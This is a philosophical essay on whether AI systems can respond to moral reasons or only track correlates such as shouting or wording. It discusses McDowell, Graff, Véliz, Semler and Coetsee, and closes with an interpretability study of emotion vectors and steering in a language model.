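A person can treat something as a reason without grasping why it is one, or the reverse. A small child may stop pulling the cat's tail because it hurts the cat, without being able to say why that matters. A torturer may understand why pain is bad for his victim and use that understanding to choose his methods.

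### A detector that listens for shouting

Suppose you have recordings of 1,000 scenes in which an adult deals with a child. The adult treats the child unjustly in 300 of them, and shouts in 285 of those. The adult also shouts in 35 of the 700 scenes where the treatment is fine. A detector that labels a scene unjust whenever the adult shouts is right about 285 of the unjust scenes and 665 of the others, or 95% of all the scenes.

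Suppose we now add 100 scenes of quiet cruelty, such as a father calmly locking a toddler in a dark cupboard for dropping an ice cream. We also add 100 scenes of loud play, such as an aunt roaring like a bear as she chases her delighted nephew. The detector gets all 200 wrong, but its total score falls only to 950 out of 1,200, or about 79%, which could still look respectable.

The problem was already there in the original recordings. In 50 of them, there was shouting without injustice or injustice without shouting, and the detector got all 50 wrong. So you can learn little from a high score about what a detector tracks unless you check such cases separately. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, makes the related complaint that tests of language models focus mainly on whether the models match human judgments.

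A different detector responds to whether the adult hurts the child and whether the child did anything to deserve it. Desert is a moral notion, so suppose engineers have replaced it with non-moral facts, such as the child's age and whether he meant to do what he did. This harm detector gets all 1,200 scenes right.

But the harm detector doesn't treat injustice as a reason against anything. It would work as well for a sadist looking for scenes to enjoy as for a child protection agency. Whether its label leads anyone to stop a punishment depends on what people connect it to. It also doesn't grasp why harm and desert matter, so it would label the nurse's injection unjust.

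Philosophers disagree about whether language models respond to reasons or only detect them. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current models arguably respond to reasons to some degree, because they couldn't handle demanding conversations without tracking their users' reasons. It then asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. But a con man can track his victim's reasons while giving them no weight in deciding what to do, which is closer to detecting reasons than to responding to them.

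By contrast, Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that reasons don't guide a language model's outputs, because you can fully describe how it works as a mapping it learned from data between inputs and probable outputs. That doesn't follow. A neuroscientist might one day describe everything that happens in your brain without mentioning reasons, but that wouldn't show that you never act for reasons. Changing the case and seeing how the model responds, as in the tests above, would give better evidence than either argument.

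### Why the list of features might never end

You could fix the harm detector by adding an exception for treatment that benefits the child, but you would then need to account for beatings that do make a child more obedient, which may benefit him in some ways. McDowell thinks that however carefully you write down your moral outlook as a set of rules, you will keep finding cases where applying them mechanically strikes you as wrong. This needn't mean you have changed your mind, since your view may never have fitted a set of rules.

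On his account, a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he calls "a sort of perceptual capacity". Suppose you are about to leave for a party when you learn that a friend is in trouble and needs comforting. You care about both your friend and the party, and a general ranking of the two wouldn't settle every such case. If you are kind, you see your friend's trouble as the salient fact, and for now the party gives you no reason to go, not even a weaker one.

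McDowell takes this use of "salient" from David Wiggins. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980), Wiggins reads Aristotle as holding that practical wisdom includes working out what your ends are, as well as how to achieve them. For example, if you want to be a good friend, you first have to work out what that would involve tonight.

Martha Nussbaum doubts that rules could be enough for another reason: friendships have features that can't recur, such as a particular shared history. Rules can cover only features that can recur, so she argues that they will leave out something that matters. She compares moral skill to improvising jazz. *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) quotes her argument and applies these ideas to machines.

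Her argument isn't decisive. A rule can mention that a friend nursed you through a long illness, even though it can't mention your history with one particular friend. If being nursed gives you a special obligation to that friend, it is hard to see why someone else with exactly the same kind of history wouldn't have the same obligation to their friend. So the uniqueness of friendships may show only that a complete description of what matters would be extremely long.

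McDowell's own argument is about rules in general. In an example from Wittgenstein, a pupil who has learned to add 2 gets as far as 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is going on as before. His earlier answers didn't rule this out, and he could misapply any further rule you gave him for interpreting the first one. According to McDowell, people apply rules in the same way because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes shared interests, feelings and a sense of which things are similar.

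If that is right, even arithmetic depends on something that isn't written down, so we can't object to moral skill on the grounds that it does too. But this doesn't show that moral skill can't be written down, since people do write down rules for arithmetic. McDowell's case that it can't rests mostly on the plausible observation that nobody has a moral code they would be willing to apply mechanically.

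Jackson and his co-authors reject the view that morality has no finite set of exceptionless principles. One argument for their position is that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, so the examples must have something general in common. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, replies that this doesn't follow. The dispute matters less for machines than it seems to, because a pattern can exist even if no one can state it. You can recognise a friend's face without being able to write down how, and so can a neural network. Graff notes that Dancy has suggested neural networks as a model of moral learning. In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained one on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and it extended them to new cases with some accuracy. So if morality can't be written down, that is a problem for machines that follow written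 rules, but not necessarily for machines that learn from examples.

### Graff's argument against both kinds of machine

Graff thinks neither kind of machine can have full moral sensitivity, which is the ability to tell which features of a situation matter morally, and how. He is asking only whether machines could reliably do the right thing, not whether they could be full moral agents.

His example of a rule-following machine is a healthcare robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. The robot has a rule to alert the family if refusing raises the risk of a deadly illness. But whether it should alert them depends on things like how clearly the patient is thinking and how overbearing his family is. If the rule covered only families who are appropriately concerned, the robot would need more rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show in countless ways.

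People miss such things too. Graff answers that you can correct a person by pointing out what she overlooked, but programmers can only give the robot another rule, which fixes one kind of mistake. This seems right for work as varied as nursing. Graff allows that rules may be enough where decisions should be impersonal, as in rationing scarce treatment after a disaster. But public decisions can also need sensitivity. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms instead of looking at individual cases.

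A machine that learns from examples can pick up features that nobody listed. Graff worries that it may pick up the wrong ones, because any set of examples fits many different patterns, and the machine gets only a label, such as "wrong". A child sees the point of a moral example because she shares natural reactions and an upbringing with the person teaching her. She understands the question "How would you feel if someone did that to you?"

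Suppose a robot learns from examples to stop a patient from buying bread, because gluten would make him ill. It may have learned to track the shape of bread, which only correlates with gluten. If so, it will also stop him from buying gluten-free bread, for no good reason. Graff adds that image classifiers have made stranger mistakes, such as calling a panda a gibbon after researchers altered a picture in ways people can hardly see.

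More examples might not solve the problem. What matters in a moral situation can include people's shared memories, which are hard to put into training data. Society also changes, and a machine that learned from past situations may not handle new ones well, such as those involving recreational drones. Graff concludes that a machine might act as well as good people do, but that we couldn't reliably predict this.

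### Learning from the record of human life

Graff's argument is weakest on how machines learn. He mentions language models, but only as evidence that machines can learn some skills nobody can write down. He still describes moral training as attaching labels to situations. Language models also learn from an enormous record of people accusing, explaining, apologising and making excuses. That record includes explanations of why gluten is bad for some people, so a language model that could read the packet would be unlikely to make the robot's mistake.

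Graff also says that we can't correct a neural network by asking it to imagine someone else's point of view. People now often do this with language models. If you tell a model that it has ignored how the patient feels about his family, it can revise its advice. The revision may not last beyond that conversation, and the model may only be deferring to you. But you can check how far the correction carries over, for instance by correcting the model about bread and then asking about gluten-free beer.

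The signs that Graff takes to show understanding are questionable too. He thinks we trust a corrected person partly because of her tone of voice and gestures when she says she sees our point. But a remorseful tone only correlates with moral understanding, as shouting does with cruelty. A liar can fake the tone, and someone who does understand might apologise by letter, where no one hears her tone of voice. How a person treats the next patient is better evidence, and we can get that kind of evidence about machines.

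The example of the pupil who writes 1,004 doesn't count only against machines either. McDowell says it isn't meant to make us doubt that other people will go on correctly, and he allows that a person's physiology might provide a good scientific argument for expecting them not to go astray. Research on how a neural network works could then give us similar grounds for confidence in the network. So a shared form of life isn't the only possible basis for trusting a person or a machine to go on in the right way.

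Still, reading about a form of life is different from living it. Florka's *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* takes up Graff's argument and suggests that machines may need to interact with the world through a body to acquire the concepts that moral sensitivity requires. People may well acquire those concepts that way, but that doesn't show it is the only way.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model inherits its apparent grasp of meaning from the people who wrote its training text. That isn't a defect in itself, because children inherit most of their moral understanding too. But people who write about cruelty usually use disapproving words, so a model could learn to respond to the words rather than the cruelty. To test this with written equivalents of quiet cruelty and loud play, you could describe the toddler in the cupboard in the cheerful style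 of a parenting blog and the aunt's game in the style of a police report.

So Graff is right that machines that learn from examples may track correlates. But we need experiments to find out whether a particular model does, and its lack of a human life doesn't settle the question.

### Learning justice from past rulings

The difference between correlates and reasons has practical consequences in courts. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) uses "moral perception" to mean seeing other people as having minds and as mattering. You do this when you feel that your child is shivering and quickly wrap him up. People often fail at it. For example, they have long misread autistic people's gestures as meaningless, though a parent can gradually learn what an autistic child's gestures mean.

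Van Grunsven thinks modern law, at its best, helps people see each other better, and she fears that AI will disrupt this in four ways. Courts would respond less to defendants as particular people. Judges and lawyers would get less training and practice in doing so. Legislators would write laws around what machines can measure. People whom the law overlooks would lose hope of changing it.

Her most convincing argument is about systems that learn to predict decisions from past ones. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, but she reports that employers won 92% of the court cases in its first ten years. A system that learned from those rulings would probably side with employers even when the employer had wrongly refused an adjustment. Human judges also follow precedent, but they can overturn it, and they change their minds and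 eventually retire.

Past rulings are at best correlated with justice. You can test whether a system relies on them by asking whether its answer to a new case would have been different if earlier judges had been fairer but the facts of the case were the same. If so, the system is tracking what judges have done rather than what the employee is owed.

Van Grunsven also objects that these systems reduce people to quantifiable data, but this is less convincing for systems that can read. If a defendant writes that he missed a hearing because his daughter was in hospital, his letter still contains that explanation when a computer stores it as numbers. The important question is whether that information reaches the system and affects its answer in the right way.

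She adds that meeting a defendant in person can make a judge set aside a generalisation. That is plausible, but she accepts that a judge's prejudices can also influence what he sees in the defendant. She also claims that machines can't have moral perception because another person can't affect them. Whether that is right depends on what being affected involves and whether it requires feeling.

She tentatively suggests that AI could help judges by pointing out where bias may have influenced their decisions. To do that reliably, a system would have to compare each decision with the facts that ought to settle it. If it only compared decisions with past rulings, and those rulings were biased, it might flag a fair judge as biased.

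## Could a system that feels nothing respond to moral reasons?

Suppose someone who has never felt pain is standing on your foot. You ask him to move because it hurts, and he does. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) doubts that he is responding to the reason you gave. Her moral zombies behave just like people but feel nothing, much like the duplicate that watched the toddler's punishment. She thinks computer systems are partial moral zombies that do some of what people do without feeling anything.

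Part of her argument is about how engineers build machines. If a robot sees you struggling with your shopping and offers to carry it, she says, your struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason. A killer robot can't decide to become a pacifist, and you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Programmers can only give it proxies for moral reasons, such as a rule against making people cry. A robot with that rule would refuse to vaccinate children, and adding an exception would only make the proxy more complicated.

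These are serious faults, but they don't come from a lack of feeling. A woman who can't bear to see anyone cry might also refuse to vaccinate a child, and her problem isn't that she feels too little. The claim about persuasion is out of date, since language models often revise their advice when people give them reasons, although they may only be deferring.

The rest of Véliz's argument is about feeling. When you think of hurting someone, you remember what pain is like and flinch, which helps stop you. She thinks that for a system that feels nothing, values could only be weighted items on a list. She concludes that such a system can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

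Véliz supports this with the example of psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but who feel no guilt or sympathy. She thinks they don't appreciate moral reasons and, if she is right, intelligence isn't enough. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, though perhaps less than other people, so the example can't show what happens when someone feels nothing. They may lack moral emotions, which Véliz thinks depend on being able to feel, but Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that they also have trouble governing their own behaviour, and that some may understand morality perfectly well and choose to ignore it.

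### Soldiers with the wrong motives

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related argument about war, which Simpson explains in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024). They think deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as people do, because the weapons couldn't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare the weapons to soldiers nobody should want to send into battle, such as a sociopath or a racist. They accept that large enough benefits could outweigh this objection.

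The racist soldier illustrates why motives matter, but his problem is that he responds to the wrong thing, not that he lacks feelings. The sociopath may lack both feelings and any response to moral reasons, so his case doesn't show whether a soldier could lack the feelings and still respond to the reasons.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. A machine that can't act for a wrong reason might therefore be better than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Simpson goes further and calls the original argument unsound. But you could accept the 2022 reply and still think machines can't act for reasons at all.

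Semler reports that Purves and his co-authors mention felt experience as a plausible requirement for moral judgment. In a later paper, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017) rely on it more heavily, claiming that robots can't make moral decisions or act for reasons because they aren't conscious. Semler objects that these philosophers don't explain why consciousness is needed. Purves and his co-authors also argue, as McDowell does, that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules. But that needn't prevent a machine that feels nothing from learning to respond to moral reasons from examples.

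### Why does Huck help Jim?

Coetsee, in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, explains why feeling might be needed. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, an enslaved man, to escape, although he believes this is stealing from Miss Watson and therefore wrong. Many readers think Huck deserves credit. Coetsee argues that he deserves it only if he acted for the moral reasons to help Jim, rather than doing the right thing by luck. Since Huck doesn't believe he has those reasons, he must appreciate them in some other way.

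Coetsee answers that Huck feels moral reasons. Huck feels that something like Jim's equality as a person calls for his help, with a kind of authority. Coetsee compares him to Jasmine, a young jazz pianist who knows no music theory. When the band plays a G-seventh chord in a certain way, she feels it directing her to a C-major-seventh chord, though she couldn't say why.

Coetsee reaches this answer partly by ruling out others, with the help of two invented cousins. Juliet sees Tybalt punch Benvolio and tries to make him stop. She thinks she is just soft, but she seems to appreciate Benvolio's pain as a moral reason. Her cousin Silas also tries to stop Tybalt, but something is wrong with him in each version of the story:

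- Silas has a fixation on pain, and wants to stop it the way someone might want to pop every purple balloon. So it isn't enough to care about the pain itself.
- Evolution has given Silas a mental state that happens to track pain, theft and murder, but it only makes him feel weirded out. So it isn't enough to track what is wrong.
- Seeing pain makes Silas itch, and he steps in to relieve the itch. Coetsee supposes that his state has all the same causes and effects as Juliet's, and concludes that these aren't enough either.

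According to Coetsee, what Silas lacks in each version is Juliet's feeling that Benvolio's pain calls on her to act.

But the itching Silas isn't as similar to Juliet as Coetsee supposes. If you offered him a pill for the itch, he would presumably take it and let the beating go on, while Juliet would still want the beating to stop. The Silas with the fixation might snatch a needle from a nurse who was vaccinating a child. Even without knowing how either Silas feels, we can see that neither is responding to the same reason as Juliet.

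Coetsee also describes a Silas who has had all the dispositions of an ordinary moral person since birth, but with the wrong feelings attached. For example, he feels titillated where other people feel moral admiration. This Silas would refuse the pill. He is strange, but it is much less clear that he doesn't appreciate Benvolio's pain as a reason. If titillation does spoil his appreciation, that may be because it suggests that he is acting for the thrill, which a system with no feelings couldn't do.

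Only one version of Silas has no relevant feeling. He accepts a complete moral theory from an expert and correctly works out that helping Benvolio is moral. But he doesn't feel that anything is demanded of him, or that Benvolio's pain has any bearing on what to do. We can call this cold recognition, which means classifying something as wrong or cruel with no effect on your attention, preferences or readiness to act. Coetsee is right that this Silas doesn't appreciate the pain as a reason to help. But Silas lacks both the feeling and the practical effects, so the example doesn't show which of them matters.

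Suppose Huck had the practical effects without the feeling. Jim's situation holds his attention, and he prefers Jim's freedom to his own safety. He would do the same for another person escaping slavery, even one he disliked, but he wouldn't help a murderer escape from the sheriff. He can't explain any of this, and he still believes he is doing wrong. This Huck has evaluative sensitivity, meaning that his response to value shapes his attention, preferences and actions, whether or not he feels anything.

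This explains why Huck helps Jim, and why it isn't luck that he does the right thing. It can also explain why moral reasons seem to have authority independent of what you want, which Coetsee thinks is what makes them special. If you no longer want to go for a drive tomorrow, you lose your reason to take the car to the mechanic today. But if your elderly neighbour is lonely and loves baseball, you still have a reason to take her to a game even if you stop wanting to be kind. A system could give weight to her loneliness whatever its other aims were, without feeling that it had to.

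Coetsee accepts that people can appreciate a reason without feeling it every time, as long as earlier felt experiences established that way of representing it. So perhaps the unfeeling Huck is relying on feelings he had as a child, which an AI system might never have had. But the stories about Silas don't show that such a state could only come from earlier feelings, and Coetsee doesn't argue for this separately.

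Philosophers also disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. *Consciousness and Morality* (Shepherd and Levy 2020) describes Neil Levy's view that people are responsible for an act only if they have access to the facts that give it its moral significance and can assess it against their own values. Levy thinks people in cases like Huck's don't meet this condition. If he is right, Coetsee can't assume that Huck deserves credit. Readers may also admire Huck because he feels sympathy for Jim. They would admire the unfeeling Huck less, but that wouldn't mean he had helped Jim for the wrong reason.

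### A robot with everything except feelings

Semler imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that can have any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She asks whether it could be a moral agent, which she defines roughly as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She assumes that a moral agent needs access consciousness, so the robot can use its information to reason and to control its actions.

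A moral agent first has to be able to act. On the standard view, you act intentionally when your beliefs, desires and intentions cause what you do in the right way. Semler argues that these states don't have to be felt. Kaitlyn packs her passport for Zurich because she believes Switzerland is a country, but this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and that desire needn't feel like anything either.

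Desires are the harder case. Thea wants the marker because she wants to share what she knows. Semler admits that Thea's ultimate aim may be connected to a feeling of fulfilment, but answers that Thea doesn't feel fulfilled when she wants the marker. This won't satisfy someone who thinks you can want things only if you can enjoy them. Semler relies on the more popular view that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. If that view is right, the robot can have desires.

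A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Semler thinks that having them takes more than using the word "wrong" in the right places. It also takes being able to recombine them in new thoughts and to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. But Semler thinks you can have a concept without having had the experiences that go with it. For example, you can know what sandpaper is without ever having touched any. The concept of pain has a first-personal side, which you get from being in pain, and a third-personal side, which you use to think about other people's pain. The robot would have only the third-personal side, but Semler thinks that is enough for it to know its obligations, since it would know that people want pain to stop and that causing it is bad.

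Raffaele Rodogno (2016) disagrees. As Semler explains his view, you can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly only if you have learned when certain emotions are called for, and you can't fully grasp the concept without having felt moral emotions. Rodogno imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But colours also make people feel calm or happy, and he thinks she can't grasp these connections, because they depend on what the colours look like.

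Semler replies that the blind woman still has the concept of red, even if she can't draw certain conclusions. She may be able to draw them after all, since she can learn that blue calms people and might guess that red makes them angry because it is the colour of fire and blood. This is a good reply, and it also applies to wrongness. Someone who has never been indignant can still learn from other people which acts merit indignation.

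Semler adds that a zombie would use the concept of wrongness exactly as people do. That would refute Rodogno if his claim were only about using the concept correctly. But Rodogno could say that the zombie uses the concept without fully grasping it, and then the example wouldn't support either side.

### Noticing a reason and being moved by it

The next capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason, and being able to change course because of it. For example, Aleks can take a short route home and injure a bystander, or take a longer route and hurt nobody. He is sensitive to the injury if he notices that it matters morally, and he treats it as a reason if he counts it against taking the short route. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. Someone might know that pain counts against an act but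 be bad at recognizing pain in people's faces.

The robot could notice someone's pain without feeling anything, since people also find out about pain by being told. It could also change what it does when it learns new facts, as a woman would in another of Semler's examples. She is dividing money between two people, and would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other.

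It is harder to show that the robot could treat something as a reason. Semler says the robot acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right. But a good person normally helps because the stranger needs it, not from a general desire to do right. Coetsee mentions the objection that such a desire makes a fetish of morality. Semler can avoid this objection because she also says the robot could simply want other people to be well off. But we would then need to know how this desire differs from the urge of the man who turns on every radio he sees.

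Véliz would say the difference is feeling, since she thinks an agent has to feel the pull of a reason. But the man might feel his urge intensely and still see nothing good about the radios being on. If he thought the music would cheer up his neighbours, he would have a reason, and he would stop if they told him they hated it. A robot that wanted a patient to be comfortable could respond in the same way. It would stop adjusting her pillows when she said they were fine, and it wouldn't try to prevent an injection she needed. It would be responding to her comfort as a reason, and nothing in this description requires it to feel anything.

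Semler replies to Véliz that people often feel the pull of reasons, but they can also reason their way to a decision without feeling it, and sometimes they have to do the right thing against their feelings. If we found out that feelings had played no part in a woman's flexible and sensible moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. The example suggests that feeling isn't what makes a decision responsive to reasons, but it doesn't prove that a being without any feelings could make such decisions, since this woman presumably has feelings at other times.

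Some philosophers would object that the robot could never be motivated to act morally. Semler replies that most philosophers don't believe people act only for their own pleasure. But Véliz doesn't believe people act only for pleasure either. When you pity someone, you feel something, but you want *their* suffering to end. Semler's better reply is that the robot could have desires about other people. It might even have more of these than desires about itself, since it wouldn't enjoy getting what it wanted.

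### Knowing what suffering is like

The last capacity on Semler's list is moral understanding. On the account she takes from the philosopher Alison Hills, if you understand why an act is wrong, you can follow someone's explanation, explain it in your own words, and work out what the same kind of reason implies about similar acts. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

Véliz thinks something would still be missing. In her view, you need some experience of pleasure and pain to start from. She doesn't say you need to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

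Semler answers that you can grasp the moral importance of being a refugee without having been one, and understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine its suffering. She also argues that having been sad doesn't entitle someone who has never been depressed to say that they understand depression. But the people in these examples have all suffered in some way, so the examples are compatible with Véliz's view. Semler recognises this, and asks her opponents to explain why a little experience of pain should help anyone to understand morality in general.

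Shepherd and Levy discuss a view of Guy Kahane's that offers part of an explanation. Kahane thinks that suffering is bad because of what it is like. He argues that we can't make sense of someone having exactly the experience of excruciating pain without its being bad at all. If he is right, a robot that has never felt anything could know what causes suffering, how hard people try to avoid it, and that it is bad, but it wouldn't know what makes it bad. Semler describes the robot as missing only the knowledge of what pain feels like. On Kahane's view, that is a large gap, because what pain feels like is the main thing wrong with cruelty.

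But you don't have to know everything about a reason to respond to it. A nurse who was born unable to feel physical pain might give a patient morphine because he is in pain, and more when he tells her it is getting worse. She doesn't know what his pain is like, but it would be odd to say that it wasn't her reason. She has presumably been unhappy in other ways, so she isn't exactly like the robot, but she knows how much he is suffering from what he says and does, not from her own unhappiness. Semler quotes a similar point by the philosopher Lidal Dror, who says that what really matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, not exactly what the hurt feels like.

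The robot could still make mistakes because it doesn't know what suffering is like. It would have to judge how bad an experience is from what people say and do, so it might misjudge kinds of suffering that people rarely describe, or pain that animals hide. People make these mistakes too, but they can sometimes correct them by remembering how something felt. The robot's lack of feeling would matter less for wrongs that don't depend mainly on suffering, such as breaking a promise to someone who never finds out.

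### Could you blame it?

A system might respond to moral reasons without being responsible for what it does. Véliz thinks locking a robot in a cell would be pointless because the robot wouldn't value its freedom. She also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That worry is a good practical reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that a machine couldn't be responsible. More than one party can be to blame for the same harm, as when a company tells an employee to lie.

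Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that what it did was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She doesn't see why it should escape responsibility just because it doesn't feel for the victim. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues on more practical grounds that useful military robots should be able to understand and respond to blame, because they would have to tell combatants from non-combatants and would sometimes get this wrong.

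If the purpose of blame is to get the robot to recognise a mistake and act differently, the robot doesn't need feelings. But people who blame someone often want him to feel guilty, and people who punish someone usually want him to suffer. It would make no sense to want either from the robot. Semler accepts that philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, such as P. F. Strawson, won't be convinced by her argument. So whether the robot could be responsible depends partly on what responsibility is, which she doesn't try to settle.

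She does answer the complaint that her robot counts as a moral agent only because she has watered down the idea. If only conscious actions counted, she says, then many things that people do without thinking wouldn't count either. This is a good answer to the view that every moral action has to be conscious, but it doesn't answer the view she set out to challenge, which is that a moral agent must be *capable* of consciousness. Her opponents still have to say which part of moral agency needs feeling. They can perhaps point to responsibility, but they haven't shown that responding to reasons needs feeling.

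In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that the AI systems of the time had no mental states and only minimal moral competence. She also thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to such systems, even if their outputs are accurate, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. Her view is close to that of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on weapons, but her reason isn't that the systems feel nothing. She adds that if there were artificial moral agents, their lack of consciousness could still make them unsuitable for some roles in the moral community.

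Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu also separates moral behaviour from moral agency, but she starts from Kant's ethics, in which you test the principle, or maxim, behind your action. People often object that Kant's rules ignore context. For example, a promise may not bind you if someone forced you to make it. Some of Kant's defenders reply that people use practical judgment to work out which facts matter. According to the University of Kansas's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025), Sanwoolu thinks transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can do the same job because they are sensitive to context. She concludes that AI systems could form maxims that account for the morally important facts without being moral agents, just as children can copy honest behaviour before they are fully moral agents.

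But a system that is sensitive to context might still rely on a correlate of the morally relevant facts, such as the wording of a question about a forced promise. If it picked out the facts themselves, and its maxims guided its choices, it would be responding to moral reasons even if Sanwoolu is right that it isn't a moral agent. If it stated the maxims but they didn't affect its choices, it would be like the Silas who correctly works out that he should help Benvolio but isn't moved to do it.

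## Do language models have states that do the work of emotions?

A language model can say that the toddler's punishment was cruel, but it might recognize the cruelty without being moved by it, like the Silas who only works out what is right. To establish that a model has evaluative sensitivity, you would have to show that registering cruelty changes what it does even when nobody has asked for a moral verdict.

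Suppose you ask a model to shorten a school's behaviour policy, and one paragraph allows staff to lock small children in a cupboard. A model with only cold recognition shortens that paragraph like any other, even though it would call the practice cruel if asked. A model with evaluative sensitivity gives the paragraph more attention, mentions it to you, and is less likely to write a version that makes it sound reasonable. It should respond the same way to a care home that leaves its residents in wet beds. If it doesn't, it may have learned to respond only to cases like the cupboard, rather than to cruelty in general.

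### Affect as a way of learning value

In people, the affective system, which produces emotions, moods, likes and dislikes, seems to do much of this work. Some researchers describe its responses as fast and automatic, like the effect of pushing a button, which would be a reason to distrust the moral intuitions it produces. The philosopher Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, contrasts this with evidence from neuroscience that the affective system learns flexibly. On his view, it builds a picture of how good, bad or risky different situations and actions are, and this picture guides people before they deliberate. A nurse who has upset a few patients by hurrying may slow down when someone goes quiet, without being able to say why.

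It isn't obvious which of an emotion's functions need feeling, but representing value and acting on it don't seem to. In reinforcement learning, programs already learn value from outcomes. After the program acts, it receives a number, called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. A chess program trained this way can rate a position as bad long before it loses a piece, and avoid such positions, presumably without dread.

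It is more plausible that feeling starts the learning. Your disgust at a meal may be the signal that teaches you to avoid the restaurant. In a machine, reward could provide this signal, but engineers decide what to reward. An animal learns through pain what is bad for it without anyone's help, although evolution arguably did for animals what engineers do for machines. So a machine could learn value without feeling, but what it learned to value would depend heavily on what people had chosen to reward.

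### Could a machine be angry without feeling anything?

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that some emotions don't require feeling. His example is anger, which Buddhist and yogic practices teach people to regulate. Suppose a colleague wrongs you just before you have to give a talk. You breathe slowly until the tension and the hot feeling have gone, but you haven't changed your mind about your colleague, and you may confront him afterwards. Vaidya thinks you are still angry during the talk. If so, neither the feeling nor the bodily arousal is essential to anger, and your judgment that he wronged you is what remains of it.

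A machine that could make this judgment could be angry. Vaidya thinks it would need access consciousness, which he connects with general intelligence, and he sees no barrier in principle to a machine having both. But talking like an angry person wouldn't be enough. He also thinks rage, sympathy and compassion do require feeling, so his conclusion covers only some emotions.

You could object that the breathing got rid of your anger and left something else. Vaidya considers a version of this objection in which every change in feeling or heart rate produces a new kind of anger, and replies that there would then be absurdly many kinds. But a critic needs to distinguish only two states, anger and the calm judgment that remains after it. Forty years after you stopped being angry with a boy at school, you may still think he wronged you. Vaidya's view seems to imply that you are angry with him now.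 It also implies that someone trembling on the glass platform, who judges that she is safe, has the feelings that go with fear but isn't afraid. Vaidya accepts this, but it is hard to believe.

His example is more convincing if something besides the judgment remains. During the talk you are still ready to confront your colleague, and you would notice at once if he walked in. You are not ready to respond to the boy from school in this way. A machine that judged that someone had been wronged, and was ready to act on that judgment in this way, would have evaluative sensitivity, and it would then matter much less whether we called its state anger.

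### Emotion concepts inside Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a search for states of roughly this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the most capable language models when they studied it. They began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The stories couldn't use the word or its synonyms. In one story for "nervous", a player paces outside the coach's office with sweaty palms.

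They then ran the stories back through the model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations, which it revises in a series of layers. The researchers averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion, leaving out the first few dozen words of each, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral conversations. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call an emotion vector. The "afraid" vector is active to the extent that the model's activations point in its direction.

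To check whether the "afraid" vector was only picking up frightening words, the researchers wrote a message in which a user has taken some Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain, and they changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, "afraid" became more active just before the model's reply, and "calm" became less active. In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, though only in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with the rest of the message. The vector seems to have responded to the danger. It can't simply have been registering the user's mood, because this user isn't frightened.

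### From recognition to preference and action

A response to danger could still be recognition without emotion, so the researchers also tested the model's preferences. They asked which of two activities it would prefer, for every pair from a list of 64 and in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rate players by their results against each other. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

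They then measured how active the emotion vectors were as the model read about each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74).

To test whether the vectors influence the choices, the researchers used steering, adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. They steered half of the activities, left the other half alone and repeated the comparisons. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added, and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of each vector's effect closely followed its original correlation with the scores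 (r = 0.85).

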